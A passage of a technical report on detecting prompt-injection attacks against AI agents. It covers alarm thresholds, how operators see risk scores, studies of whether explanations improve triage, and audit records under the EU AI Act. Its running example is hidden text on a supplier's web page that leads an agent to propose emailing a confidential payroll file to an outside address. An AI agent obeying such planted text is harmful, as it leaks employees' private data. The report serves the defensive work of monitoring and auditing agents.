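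Even with a well-chosen threshold, some days will be busy. If alarms were independent and averaged 40 a day, about one day in 20 would bring more than 50. Real alarms come in bursts, for example when finance staff all run the same month-end task, so the team needs a rule for handling the overflow. Operators should review alarms in order of score, especially since an attacker might flood the queue. The system could also hold the riskiest actions until someone reviews them, if users can tolerate the wait.

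Automatic responses need a separate threshold. A blocked action takes no operator time at first, but it can make a user's whole task fail. The team should therefore set the blocking threshold by how many legitimate tasks it is willing to interrupt.

Operators' verdicts will gradually provide better data, but only about sessions above the threshold. Using two or three of the 40 reviews on sessions just below it would show whether the detector is missing attacks there. Reviewing random sessions from the whole day would be less useful because nearly all would be harmless.

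### What the operator should see

The same score can appear in an alarm as a probability, a band or a rank.

A probability is the only one of the three that an operator can compare directly with the cost threshold. It is also the hardest to get right, because it depends on a base rate the team can only estimate. Even a correct probability may mislead an operator, who may close an alarm marked "4%" without reading it, although 4% is 40 times the average risk at this base rate. A count such as "Of the last 80 alarms like this one, 3 were attacks" may be clearer. The alarm should also give the period the count covers, since attackers and agents both change.

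Bands such as "high" and "medium" are quick to read, and a team can attach a procedure to each. But they hide differences within a band and exaggerate small differences at its edges. The band limits also have to suit the decision. In the simulation by Chowdhury and Tanvir, "high uncertainty" means a probability near 0.5, but the decision changes at 0.091, so an operator would see a borderline alert at 0.10 labeled "low uncertainty".

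A rank, such as "third of today's 40", needs no calibration or base rate because it depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the safest choice for sorting a queue. But the top alarm on a quiet day may be harmless, and an operator can't tell from a rank when to stop reading. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) similarly distinguishes ranking prompts well from deciding which ones to block under a limit on false positives. A detector can have acceptable overall results and still block too many legitimate prompts.

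A sensible design would sort the queue by rank and show each alarm's band with that band's recent record: "High. In the last three months, 6 of 80 alarms in this band were attacks." If a band has had only a few alarms, the display should show that and leave out the percentage.

The raw score belongs in the case details, because its meaning can change whenever the team retrains the detector. When Shire and Kim trained the same kind of detector with five different random seeds, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. After each update, an operator who had learned to worry at 0.8 would have to relearn which scores are worrying, and the team would have to repeat the silent run before turning the alarms back on.

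## Testing whether explanations improve operators' decisions

An alarm could show quoted log entries, attributions or a count of past alarms beside the risk score. A team can find out which of these helps only by having operators use them to judge alarms. Researchers have run such tests on network alerts and card payments, and the results conflict, partly because "helps" can mean several things.

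### Four outcomes

Suppose a team adds attributions to the payroll alarm. It could then measure any of the following:

- Liking: operators say that the attributions are useful, or that they trust the detector more.
- Understanding: operators can predict what score the detector would give if, say, the recipient were known.
- Accuracy: operators choose the right action more often.
- Speed: operators choose an action sooner.

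A good result on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. In experiments, Buçinca and colleagues found that neither people's ratings of explanations nor their success at predicting the model's output indicated how much the explanations helped them with a real task (cited in Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*). For example, an operator may correctly predict that the detector will give an email to a new auditor a score of 0.91 and still not know that the email is legitimate.

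### What analysts say about explanations

Two studies close to SOC work collected opinions. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 practitioners and interviewed 24, all with at least a year of SOC experience. During triage, interviewees wanted signs of compromise and next steps, and they rarely mentioned using graphs of feature contributions. The researchers coded interview statements for trust and complexity, then drew a curve on which trust peaks at a moderate level of detail. Because the curve is based on what interviewees said, it can't show how much detail starts to harm decisions.

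Participants would also accept explained outputs from a less accurate model if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. That may be sensible if they can spot the model's mistakes, but the study did not test whether they could.

The same paper briefly describes a pilot in which analysts triaged ten alerts with either basic explanations or explanations adapted to their role. The adapted explanations cut the average time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. Participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%, but this isn't clearly an improvement because a model can be confident and wrong. The description doesn't give the number of participants or the share of correct decisions.

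In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one SOC. They showed each person an alert from a handwritten rule and one from a neural network, both about a network scan. They showed the neural network's alert in three versions, one without an explanation, one with SHAP attributions, and one with attributions from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to slightly altered copies of the case.

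In Eriksson and Grov's interviews, participants saw no advantage in analysis time for either kind of alert, and they thought the neural network's alerts required more knowledge. But one participant expected to work faster because the attributions pointed to values they would never have thought of checking. In the SHAP example, the top feature was "No next header for IPv6", which could be a real clue or a quirk of the training data. Interviews can't show which, and Eriksson and Grov did not measure accuracy.

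### Security experiments that measured accuracy

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI system's recommendation about a simulated alert. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 alerts as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives, with four alerts for each type of explanation.

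| Display | Correct | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The confidence display is the closest to a bare risk score, and adding an optional rationale to it raised accuracy by 17 points. The written rationale alone was fastest, but Rajhans does not report a significant gain in accuracy over the confidence display. The counterfactual display took the most time and effort.

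These results are encouraging but hard to apply to a SOC. Only half of the participants were working analysts, and the paper doesn't report their accuracy separately. Participants spent about 20 seconds on each alert, whereas analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' field test had about five minutes per case. Rajhans calls the changed answers with the combined display "justified", but the measure counts every change, including changes from right to wrong. The paper also doesn't state how often the recommendations were wrong.

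*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that selects which information to show about a network alert. The assistant learned from the investigations of simulated analysts, which were programs trained to request groups of features before classifying an alert. Thirteen people then classified four alerts with all the features, four with only the selected ones, and four with the option to switch between the two. Only one participant had used an intrusion detection system before.

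| Display | Correct answers (of 52) | Seconds per alert | Correct on wrongly flagged alert (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 34 (65%) | 187 | 0 |
| Selected features | 45 (87%) | 142 | 7 |
| Option to switch | 34 (65%) | 183 | 0 |

People were faster and more accurate with the selected features than with all the features, but their average trust rating was slightly lower (4.95 versus 5.23). A team that asked only about trust would have missed the improvement in speed and accuracy.

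Seven of the 11 additional correct answers came from the harmless alert that the model had wrongly flagged. Operators need help with this kind of alert, but each participant saw only one per display. The option to switch always came last, so tiredness may explain its poor result. All three displays apparently included SHAP attributions, so the experiment tested which information to show, not whether attributions help.

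### Evidence from alarm and fraud review

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports the most direct test of attributions. Participants decided whether a model had been right to flag each case. They always saw the case's features and the model's confidence score, so any difference between decisions made with and without SHAP values had to come from those values.

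In the first experiment, 102 students judged whether people in census records earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged ten cases without SHAP values and then the same ten with them. Accuracy was 59% without the values and 61% with them, and a statistical test showed that the difference was smaller than five percentage points in either direction. Students also reported practically the same mental effort both times. Seeing each case twice may have encouraged them to keep their original answers.

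The second experiment avoided this problem. Fifty-seven participants, mainly graduate and PhD students, judged predictions about school mathematics results. One group saw SHAP values for one set of cases, and the other group saw them for the other set. Again, the SHAP values had no significant effect on accuracy. But the confidence interval ranged from half the odds of a correct answer to 2.6 times the odds, so the experiment could have missed a large benefit or a large harm.

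The SHAP values changed the reasons people wrote. For one student's record, 2 of the 20 participants who saw no SHAP values mentioned absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw that absences had a large SHAP value. So a written reason may repeat what was on the screen without reflecting a better decision.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional fraud analysts judge real online purchases, first with the data only, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation as well. Each explanation came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which are all attribution methods.

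The analysts were slowest but most accurate when they had only the data. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate, although they still had all the data. Adding explanations recovered part of the lost accuracy, so explanations appear to work if only the last two stages are compared. Comparing all three stages suggests leaving out both the score and the explanation. Because the analysts went through the stages in this order, practice or tiredness may also have affected the results.

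Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, new transactions and more realistic conditions. Jesus and colleagues had used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate transactions. The follow-up used the actual fraud rate among reviewed transactions, 15%, and let analysts escalate a case to a senior colleague. It also replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

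percent dollar regret = [Σ (β + δλ)v over wrongly blocked sales + Σ αv over wrongly allowed frauds] / Σ (1 + λ)v over all legitimate sales

Here v is the value of a transaction and α is the relative cost of allowing fraud. β is the chance of losing a sale after wrongly blocking it. λ is the customer's expected later business, as a multiple of the sale, and δ is the chance of losing that business.

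Two mistakes can reduce accuracy equally but differ in cost. Suppose an analyst reviews nine legitimate sales of $100 and one fraud of $900, with α = 1, β = 0.5 and no later business. A single mistake of either kind leaves the analyst with 90% accuracy, but wrongly blocking one sale costs 50/900, or 5.6%, while allowing the fraud costs 900/900, or 100%.

With these changes, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations added anything useful. They collected 500 decisions for each display, but from only three analysts, and other analysts might use explanations differently.

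They also included random and irrelevant explanations as placebos, since a real attribution ought to do better than one that only looks real.

The choice of explanation method may matter too. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) measured how well explanations matched the features that analysts consider important in fraudulent transactions. The average scores were 2.21 for TreeInterpreter, 2.15 for TreeSHAP and 2.05 for LIME, with overlapping margins of error. LIME tended to repeat the same feature from case to case, which does little to help an analyst tell fraud from legitimate purchases. The analysts in the experiment by Jesus and colleagues also liked LIME least.

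### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Suppose an agent is about to email the payroll file to a known supplier whose mailbox an attacker controls. The detector gives a low score, and the alarm adds a true and reassuring reason: "The agent has written to this address before." An operator who saw only the score might have opened the draft, but the reason makes it easier to skip that check.

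The studies show several signs of this problem. The fraud analysts were less accurate when they saw a score. In the first experiment by Weerts and colleagues, participants mentioned the model's confidence as their main evidence after the case's own features. Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically, and Amarasinghe and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations led people to trust biased models.

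Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. Suppose 80% of scores are right, and operators follow the score in 80% of cases regardless of whether it is right. Their accuracy is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Now the team adds an explanation that contains no information but sounds convincing, so operators follow the score 95% of the time:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

Accuracy has risen by nine points, but operators now accept 95% of wrong scores, up from 80%. The explanation improved accuracy because these operators were worse judges than the detector. But attackers look for cases the detector gets wrong, and an operator who follows the score can't catch those. A test therefore has to include wrong scores and report the results for them separately.

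Under-reliance, the opposite error, means rejecting a correct score. Singh and colleagues note that delaying a recommendation can reduce over-reliance but may lead experienced analysts to ignore good advice. Their display gave evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending one. An alarm about an agent could show the log evidence before the score, although none of these studies tested that order.

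### Why the results differ

| Study | Working operators? | Comparison display | Addition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajhans | Half | Alert, recommendation and confidence | Optional rationale | Accuracy rose from 65% to 82% |
| Singh and colleagues | No | All features | Selection of features | Accuracy rose from 65% to 87% |
| Weerts and colleagues, first experiment | No | Features and score | SHAP values | No meaningful difference |
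| Jesus and colleagues | Yes | Data and score | Attributions | Accuracy rose, but stayed below data only |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Yes | Data and score | Attributions | No evidence of benefit |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the comparison groups could already see. An attribution is calculated from the features, so it adds no information about the case for an operator who already has them. It can still help by drawing attention to something the operator overlooked or by exposing a mistake in the model. Operators are unlikely to overlook much when there are only five features, as in the census experiment. Singling out the important features could help much more with the network datasets that Singh and colleagues used, which have at least 47.

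Rajhans's explanations may also have given operators evidence about the alerts. According to one counterfactual, an alert would have had a lower priority if its source address had not been on a list of known threats. The operator learns from this that the address is on such a list, which is useful whether or not they care how the model works.

Some studies can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues make this criticism of an experiment by Lundberg and others, in which five anaesthesiologists predicted low blood oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with a system that showed both a risk estimate and SHAP values than unaided, but the estimate alone might have produced the whole improvement.

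The choice of cases also matters. The fraud analysts normally review only transactions for which the model's prediction is uncertain, because software approves the safest 82% and rejects the riskiest 3%. Explanations may help less with these cases than with the highest-scoring ones, which usually come first in an operator's queue.

An agent's session log is long, and the decisive entries may be many turns apart, so it resembles the network alerts more than the five-feature census records. This suggests that well-chosen log evidence should help operators considerably and that attributions should add little beyond that. A team could test both predictions.

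### A test with alarms about agents

In none of these studies did anyone judge an alarm about an AI agent. A suitable test would show operators the same recorded sessions with three displays:

- Score only: the risk score, the threshold and the proposed action.
- Score and log evidence: the same, plus the relevant entries. For the payroll alarm, these would be the file's label, the recipient's address, the employee's request and the supplier's web page.
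- Score, log evidence and attribution: the same again, plus the amount credited to each event.

Operators should be able to open the full session log whichever display they are shown, as they could at work. The software should choose the log evidence by the same rule it would use in live operation. If the experimenters chose it, they might pick the decisive entry because they already knew the answer.

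A set of 24 sessions would take two hours at five minutes each. Half could be staged attacks and half legitimate sessions, including some with benign triggers such as the email to the new auditor. Six scores should be wrong, with three attacks scored low and three legitimate sessions scored high. The experimenters should use sessions that the detector actually scored wrongly, because an invented score would have no genuine attribution to show with it. Operators should know in advance that some scores are wrong, but not how many.

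Each operator sees every session once, and the displays rotate between three groups:

| Operators | Sessions 1–8 | Sessions 9–16 | Sessions 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Score only | Score and evidence | Score, evidence and attribution |
| Group B | Score and evidence | Score, evidence and attribution | Score only |
| Group C | Score, evidence and attribution | Score only | Score and evidence |

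Each block of eight contains four attacks and two wrong scores, one of each kind. The rotation prevents an easy block or tiredness near the end from favouring one display.

The experimenters would measure:

- Correct action. Before the test, experienced operators agree on which actions are acceptable for each session. "Investigate further" and "escalate" can't always count as correct, or an operator who never made a decision would get full marks.
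- Time from opening the alarm to choosing an action.
- Acceptance of wrong scores, with rejection of right scores reported beside it.
- Quality of the written reason. Two reviewers judge whether it identifies the actual cause, without knowing which display the operator saw. Someone should first remove phrases such as "+2.5 points", which would give the display away.

The last measure matters because the analysts in the field test often decided correctly without identifying the cause.

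Comparing the first two displays shows whether log evidence helps, and comparing the last two shows whether attribution adds anything. With more participants, a display with the log but no score would be worth adding, because the fraud analysts did well with data only. A display with random attributions would be a placebo.

Having attacks in half of the sessions is unrealistic, and Amarasinghe and colleagues objected to the same choice in the earlier fraud study. But if only one session in 1,000 contained an attack, most operators would never see one during the test. A reasonable compromise is to report errors on attacks and on legitimate sessions separately, weight each type of error by the harm it causes, and recalculate the total for the attack rate in live use. This can't correct for operators being more suspicious when attacks are common.

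### How many operators the test needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a rise in accuracy from 75% to 85%. With the usual 5% risk of a false finding and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, the number of decisions for each display is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 247

Each operator makes eight decisions per display, so 31 operators would be enough if all decisions were independent. But some operators will benefit more from a display than others, which makes each operator's decisions correlated. If that correlation is 0.05, the required number of operators grows by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35. Testing two comparisons also calls for a stricter limit on false findings, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.24.

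| Calculation | Decisions per display | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, independent decisions | 247 | 31 |
| One comparison, correlated decisions | 334 | 42 |
| Two comparisons, correlated decisions | 404 | 51 |

Fifty-one working operators is more than four times the number in the field test, so several SOCs would probably have to take part. A single SOC with 12 operators would produce 96 decisions per display. Even if those decisions were independent, they would be enough to detect a rise from 75% only if it reached about 90%.

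The test would be less able to detect over-reliance, since each operator sees only two wrong scores per display. With 51 operators, that makes 102 decisions per display, roughly enough to detect a rise in acceptance of wrong scores from 40% to 60% before any correction for correlation or multiple comparisons. The test could miss a smaller but still dangerous rise. The team could include more wrong scores, but operators might then start to distrust all scores.

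Finding "no significant difference" wouldn't prove that attributions are useless. Showing, as Weerts and colleagues did, that two displays differ by less than five points would take about 1,300 independent decisions per display, or some 160 operators. Adding operators can't make up for a narrow choice of sessions. If most of the attacks are payroll thefts, the test will show which display works for payroll thefts, so different operators should see different sets of sessions where possible.

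If a display does well, the team should try it in the normal queue, mixing staged attacks with the real alarms after getting the operators' agreement. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small subset of 87 core studies on AI-driven alert screening had evidence from production or the field. They also define a measure of how much analysts' accuracy falls between the start of a shift and a later point in it, which a two-hour test can't capture well. Operators may stop reading explanations by the end of the day, even if the explanations helped them in the morning.

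## Keeping records so that an alarm can be audited

Months after an operator stops an agent, someone may ask why. By then, the team may have retrained the detector, rebuilt the profile of normal behaviour and deleted old logs, whereas researchers running an experiment keep every session, score and answer. Yu and colleagues describe a system that logs blocked actions for inspection, but they don't specify what the log should contain.

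### What to store

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical decisions to the people who own or approve them. The definition covers a model's whole life, but a single alarm needs the same link between a calculation and a person. To reproduce a score and review the decision, a team has to keep:

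- the log events behind each feature, including the user's request, the tool calls and what the tools returned
- the feature values, with "unknown" where the log had a gap
- a saved copy of the feature code and of the model
- the profile of normal behaviour, and any lists of sensitive files or risky tools
- the calibration and the thresholds in force
- the explanation, exactly as the operator saw it
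- the operator's action and reason, and any facts they learned outside the log

Auditors need the saved copies because the current versions can produce a different result. If the team adds an address to the profile in November, recomputing an October alarm against the new profile would show a known recipient, and the alarm would look like a mistake. For a tree model, the record has to point to the trained model itself as well as its settings, because training 180 trees of the same depth on different data could produce different scores.

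Even a short formula needs a version number. Corll released the code and phrase patterns for the peak-and-accumulation formula as open source, so anyone can rerun it. But the tuning results showed that a small change in the persistence factor can decide whether the formula blocks a conversation, so an auditor who used the wrong factor might conclude that a correct block was a mistake.

A total risk score alone shows little about how a detector reached it. The first version of the detector in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* combined its handwritten rules into one number. The second version separated signals such as attempts to override instructions or imitate system messages, and recorded which rules fired for each prompt. It also had features meant to prevent false alarms on educational text. A record should include anything that lowered the score, since an auditor can't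 reproduce the total without it.

Verdicts from a language model need different treatment because rerunning the model may produce a different verdict. An auditor can treat the stored verdict as an input and judge from the stored passage whether it was reasonable.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a compact format for the underlying log. The system writes a record whenever information moves between parts of the agent, for example from a web page into its context. Most fields are identifiers, labels and hashes. A hash is a short code computed from content that changes if the content changes. The record holds the hash, and the content stays in a separate store.

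Each record also includes the hash of the one before it, so an altered record no longer matches the hash stored in the next. Someone who could rewrite the whole log could still hide a change, so the team should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that the log's administrators can't edit.

At an illustrative 512 bytes per record, a run with 1,000 records takes about half a megabyte. An organisation with 2,000 such runs a day would need about a gigabyte a day, plus space for the content.

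### A record for the payroll session

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, point out that a detailed event log still leaves reviewers to work out which events mattered for a conclusion. Their system builds graphs that connect an agent's claims to the supporting evidence. An alarm can do something simpler and name the event behind each feature. This invented record uses the scorecard for outgoing emails from earlier:

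| Item | Stored entry |
|---|---|
| Alarm | Session 2291, turn 4, 5 October 2026, 10:42 |
| User's request | "Check the supplier's new prices and summarise this month's payroll costs." |
| Events | E1: fetched the supplier's page (copy stored). E2: read the payroll file (finance team's label: confidential). E3: wrote a summary. E4: proposed an email to an outside address (draft stored). |
| Features | Confidential file read: yes (E2). New recipient: yes (E4, profile). Request mentions an email: no. Request names the recipient: no. |
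| Versions | Feature code 2.3, scorecard 5 |
| Profile | Copy 12, reviewed sessions from 1 July to 30 September |
| Score | 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 |
| Threshold | Hold the action at 5 points or more |
| Calibration | "High" band: 6 of 80 alarms in the last three months were attacks |
| Explanation shown | "The agent read a confidential file at turn 2 and proposes to email an address that is not in its profile. The request does not mention an email. The system is holding the message." |
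| Facts from outside the log | 10:48, by phone: the employee did not ask for an email. |
| Action | 10:51: removed the agent's email tool and escalated |
| Reason | "The employee did not want this email, and the address appears in hidden text on the supplier's page (E1)." |
| Later verdict | Attack (senior analyst, 6 October) |

The written reason identifies the cause, which "the score was high" would not. It also depends on a phone call that no software logged, so a reviewer would not know about the call without the operator's note.

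### The replay test

In a replay test, a reviewer tries to reproduce the score and then makes the decision again. The reviewer should not have worked on the alarm, and at first should not see the operator's action, the reason for it or the later verdict.

1. Check that the stored content matches its hashes.
2. Recompute the features from the events, using the saved code and profile.
3. Recompute the score and compare it with the threshold. Here the reviewer adds 3, 2 and 1, gets 6, and confirms that the system should have held the email.
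4. Read the alarm as the operator saw it, choose an action and write down a reason. The reviewer learns about the phone call only after asking whether the employee wanted the email, because knowing what to ask is part of the decision.
5. Compare both answers with the operator's.

If the score doesn't match, the record is incomplete or the software has a fault, and the team should find out which before judging the operator. If the score matches but the operator and reviewer chose different actions, either may be wrong. For example, if the operator had closed this alarm with the reason "known supplier", the reviewer would reject the decision because the address was not in the saved profile and nothing else in the record supported the claim. The two should also talk if they chose the same action for different reasons, since one of them may have misunderstood the case.

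Agreement can be high by chance when operators close most alarms. If two people each closed 95% of alarms at random, they would agree on about 90% of them (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). The team should therefore report agreement separately for alarms that at least one person did not close. The sample should still include closed alarms, because otherwise nobody may look at them again.

A monthly sample of 20 records would find common faults but not rare ones. Even if all 20 scores matched, up to about 14% of all records could still be faulty (at 95% confidence).

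### What breaks over time

Retraining can change the reasons given for the same session. Suppose scorecard 6 gives 2 points for a confidential file and 3 for a new recipient. The payroll session still scores 6, but its main reason is now the recipient instead of the file. If the October alarm were explained again with the new scorecard, an operator who reopened it would see an explanation that nobody had acted on, so old alarms should always show the saved explanation. Operators can detect these changes by rescoring a fixed set of stored alarms with each new version and comparing the reasons as well as the scores, as in the stability checks before release.

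Yu and colleagues suggest that later versions could learn continually from new attacks. That might help detection, but the model could then change between two alarms on the same day. Releasing updates in numbered batches would keep it possible to replay an alarm on the version that raised it.

Tools and users also change. A new tool may have no risk value, or a reorganisation may give half the finance team new contacts. A model provider may also replace a model but keep its name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of a shared format for software logs, has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, which makes some of these replacements visible.

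Operators can check for drift by counting each feature's values every week, along with "unknown" values and calls to unlisted tools. If 5% of 1,000 weekly emails normally go to new recipients, the count would usually vary by chance between about 36 and 64. Emails come in bursts, so the real range is wider, but a count of 150 would still justify reviewing some examples. The count alone can't show whether the cause is, for example, a new supplier list or an attack.

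Logs expire at different times. A score may stay on file for a year while the web page it was based on is deleted after 30 days, leaving a hash of a page nobody can read. If a record depends on five stores and each has a 98% chance of still holding its part, only about 90% of records will be complete. Each month, someone should pick records of different ages and try to open everything they point to. The team also needs a way to suspend deletion during an investigation.

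Feedback labels can mislead retraining when they don't separate false alarms from benign triggers. Suppose operators close 40 alarms as "false positive". Ten are false alarms, and 30 are benign triggers in which the agent had permission to send a confidential file to a new recipient. If the team retrains on all 40 as ordinary benign sessions, the model may learn that sending confidential files to new recipients is usually harmless and miss a real theft.

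Yu and colleagues label sessions only as benign or adversarial, which would hide this difference. A form with four choices (attack, false alarm, benign trigger and undetermined) would preserve it. To check the labels, a second person should relabel a sample each month without seeing the original labels. Some disagreement is likely, as there was over one case in Moosmann and colleagues' field test.

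### Evidence and users' data

The user's request and the content the agent read are often the best evidence in a record, but they can also contain salaries, health details or private messages. OpenTelemetry's format makes message text opt-in. An older version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, requires software that can capture prompts to offer a way to turn this off, partly for privacy. With message text off, the log might record that the agent called its email tool but not what the employee had asked for. The scorecard adds a point because the request doesn't mention an email, and nobody could check that without the request's text.

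A team can reduce this conflict by keeping less text and restricting who can read it. For the payroll alarm, the reviewer needs the request, the passage with the hidden instruction and the recipient's address. The file's name, label and hash can usually replace the salaries. The team can keep the text in a separate store with its own access rules and deletion date, and log each time someone opens it.

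Hashing personal data doesn't make it anonymous. Someone who suspects that a hash stands for a certain email address can hash that address and compare the two hashes. A hash that also depends on a key prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

After the text is gone, a reviewer can still add up the stored feature values and compare the total with the threshold, but can't check whether those values were right. The record should show which of these checks are still possible.

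Keeping text only from sessions that raised an alarm protects most users' privacy, but it destroys the evidence of attacks that the detector missed. An attacker may also plant an instruction in the agent's memory weeks before a theft, in a session that raises no alarm. Keeping all sessions for a short period and those with alarms for longer is a reasonable compromise, though it will lose the evidence of some slow attacks.

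### What rules and standards require

None of the rules and standards described here specifically requires an internal security detector to keep the record above. The closest legal duties are in the EU AI Act and apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 12, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. For other systems, it doesn't mention feature values, thresholds or explanations.

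According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the automatically generated logs that they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws in Annex I. For most systems already in use by then, the duties begin only after a significant change in design, so a version history could become legal evidence.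 The amendment also confirms that EU data-protection law continues to apply, so the Act's logging duty doesn't let a company keep prompts without restriction.

A detector that only looks for attacks on a company's own agents will usually fall outside both groups. The European Commission says that for the product route, the system must be a regulated product or its safety component, and the product must need a third-party assessment. *Recital 55*, on ai-act-law.eu, adds that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, although it concerns critical infrastructure.

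An employer that used risk scores to assess its staff might bring the detector within the Act, because Annex III includes systems for monitoring workers' performance and behaviour. The agent itself may also be high-risk, for example if it screens job applicants, and the duties would then apply to the agent even if they did not apply to the detector. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the Commission's classification guidelines as a draft at the time of the July amendment, so a company with a borderline case should get legal advice.

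Where the duties do apply, a log of the software's activity may not show that anyone exercised oversight. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough, because many failures come from unclear roles and poor handovers between people and AI. This is the paper's interpretation of the law, not a court ruling. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* similarly says that a named reviewer with defined authority, a trigger for intervention and an escalation route can prove oversight, while an organisational chart doesn't. The payroll record has the trigger and the action, but it would also need the operator's name and authority.

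NIST's incident-response guidance fits an internal detector better, because its advice on keeping records covers all kinds of security incidents. But it is guidance, and a team still has to decide which details of a score to keep. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) addresses agents directly, recommending that developers log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, and that organisations using agents protect the logs against tampering. A reasoning trace may help an investigator, but it can be wrong about why the agent acted, so it shouldn't replace the record of what the agent read and did.

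OpenTelemetry's format could hold much of the record's data about the agent. It has fields for the agent's version, the conversation and the model, and a standard name for running a tool. A team could attach its scores and operators' decisions to the same conversation identifier. The format is still in development and its field names may change, so each record should include the format version.
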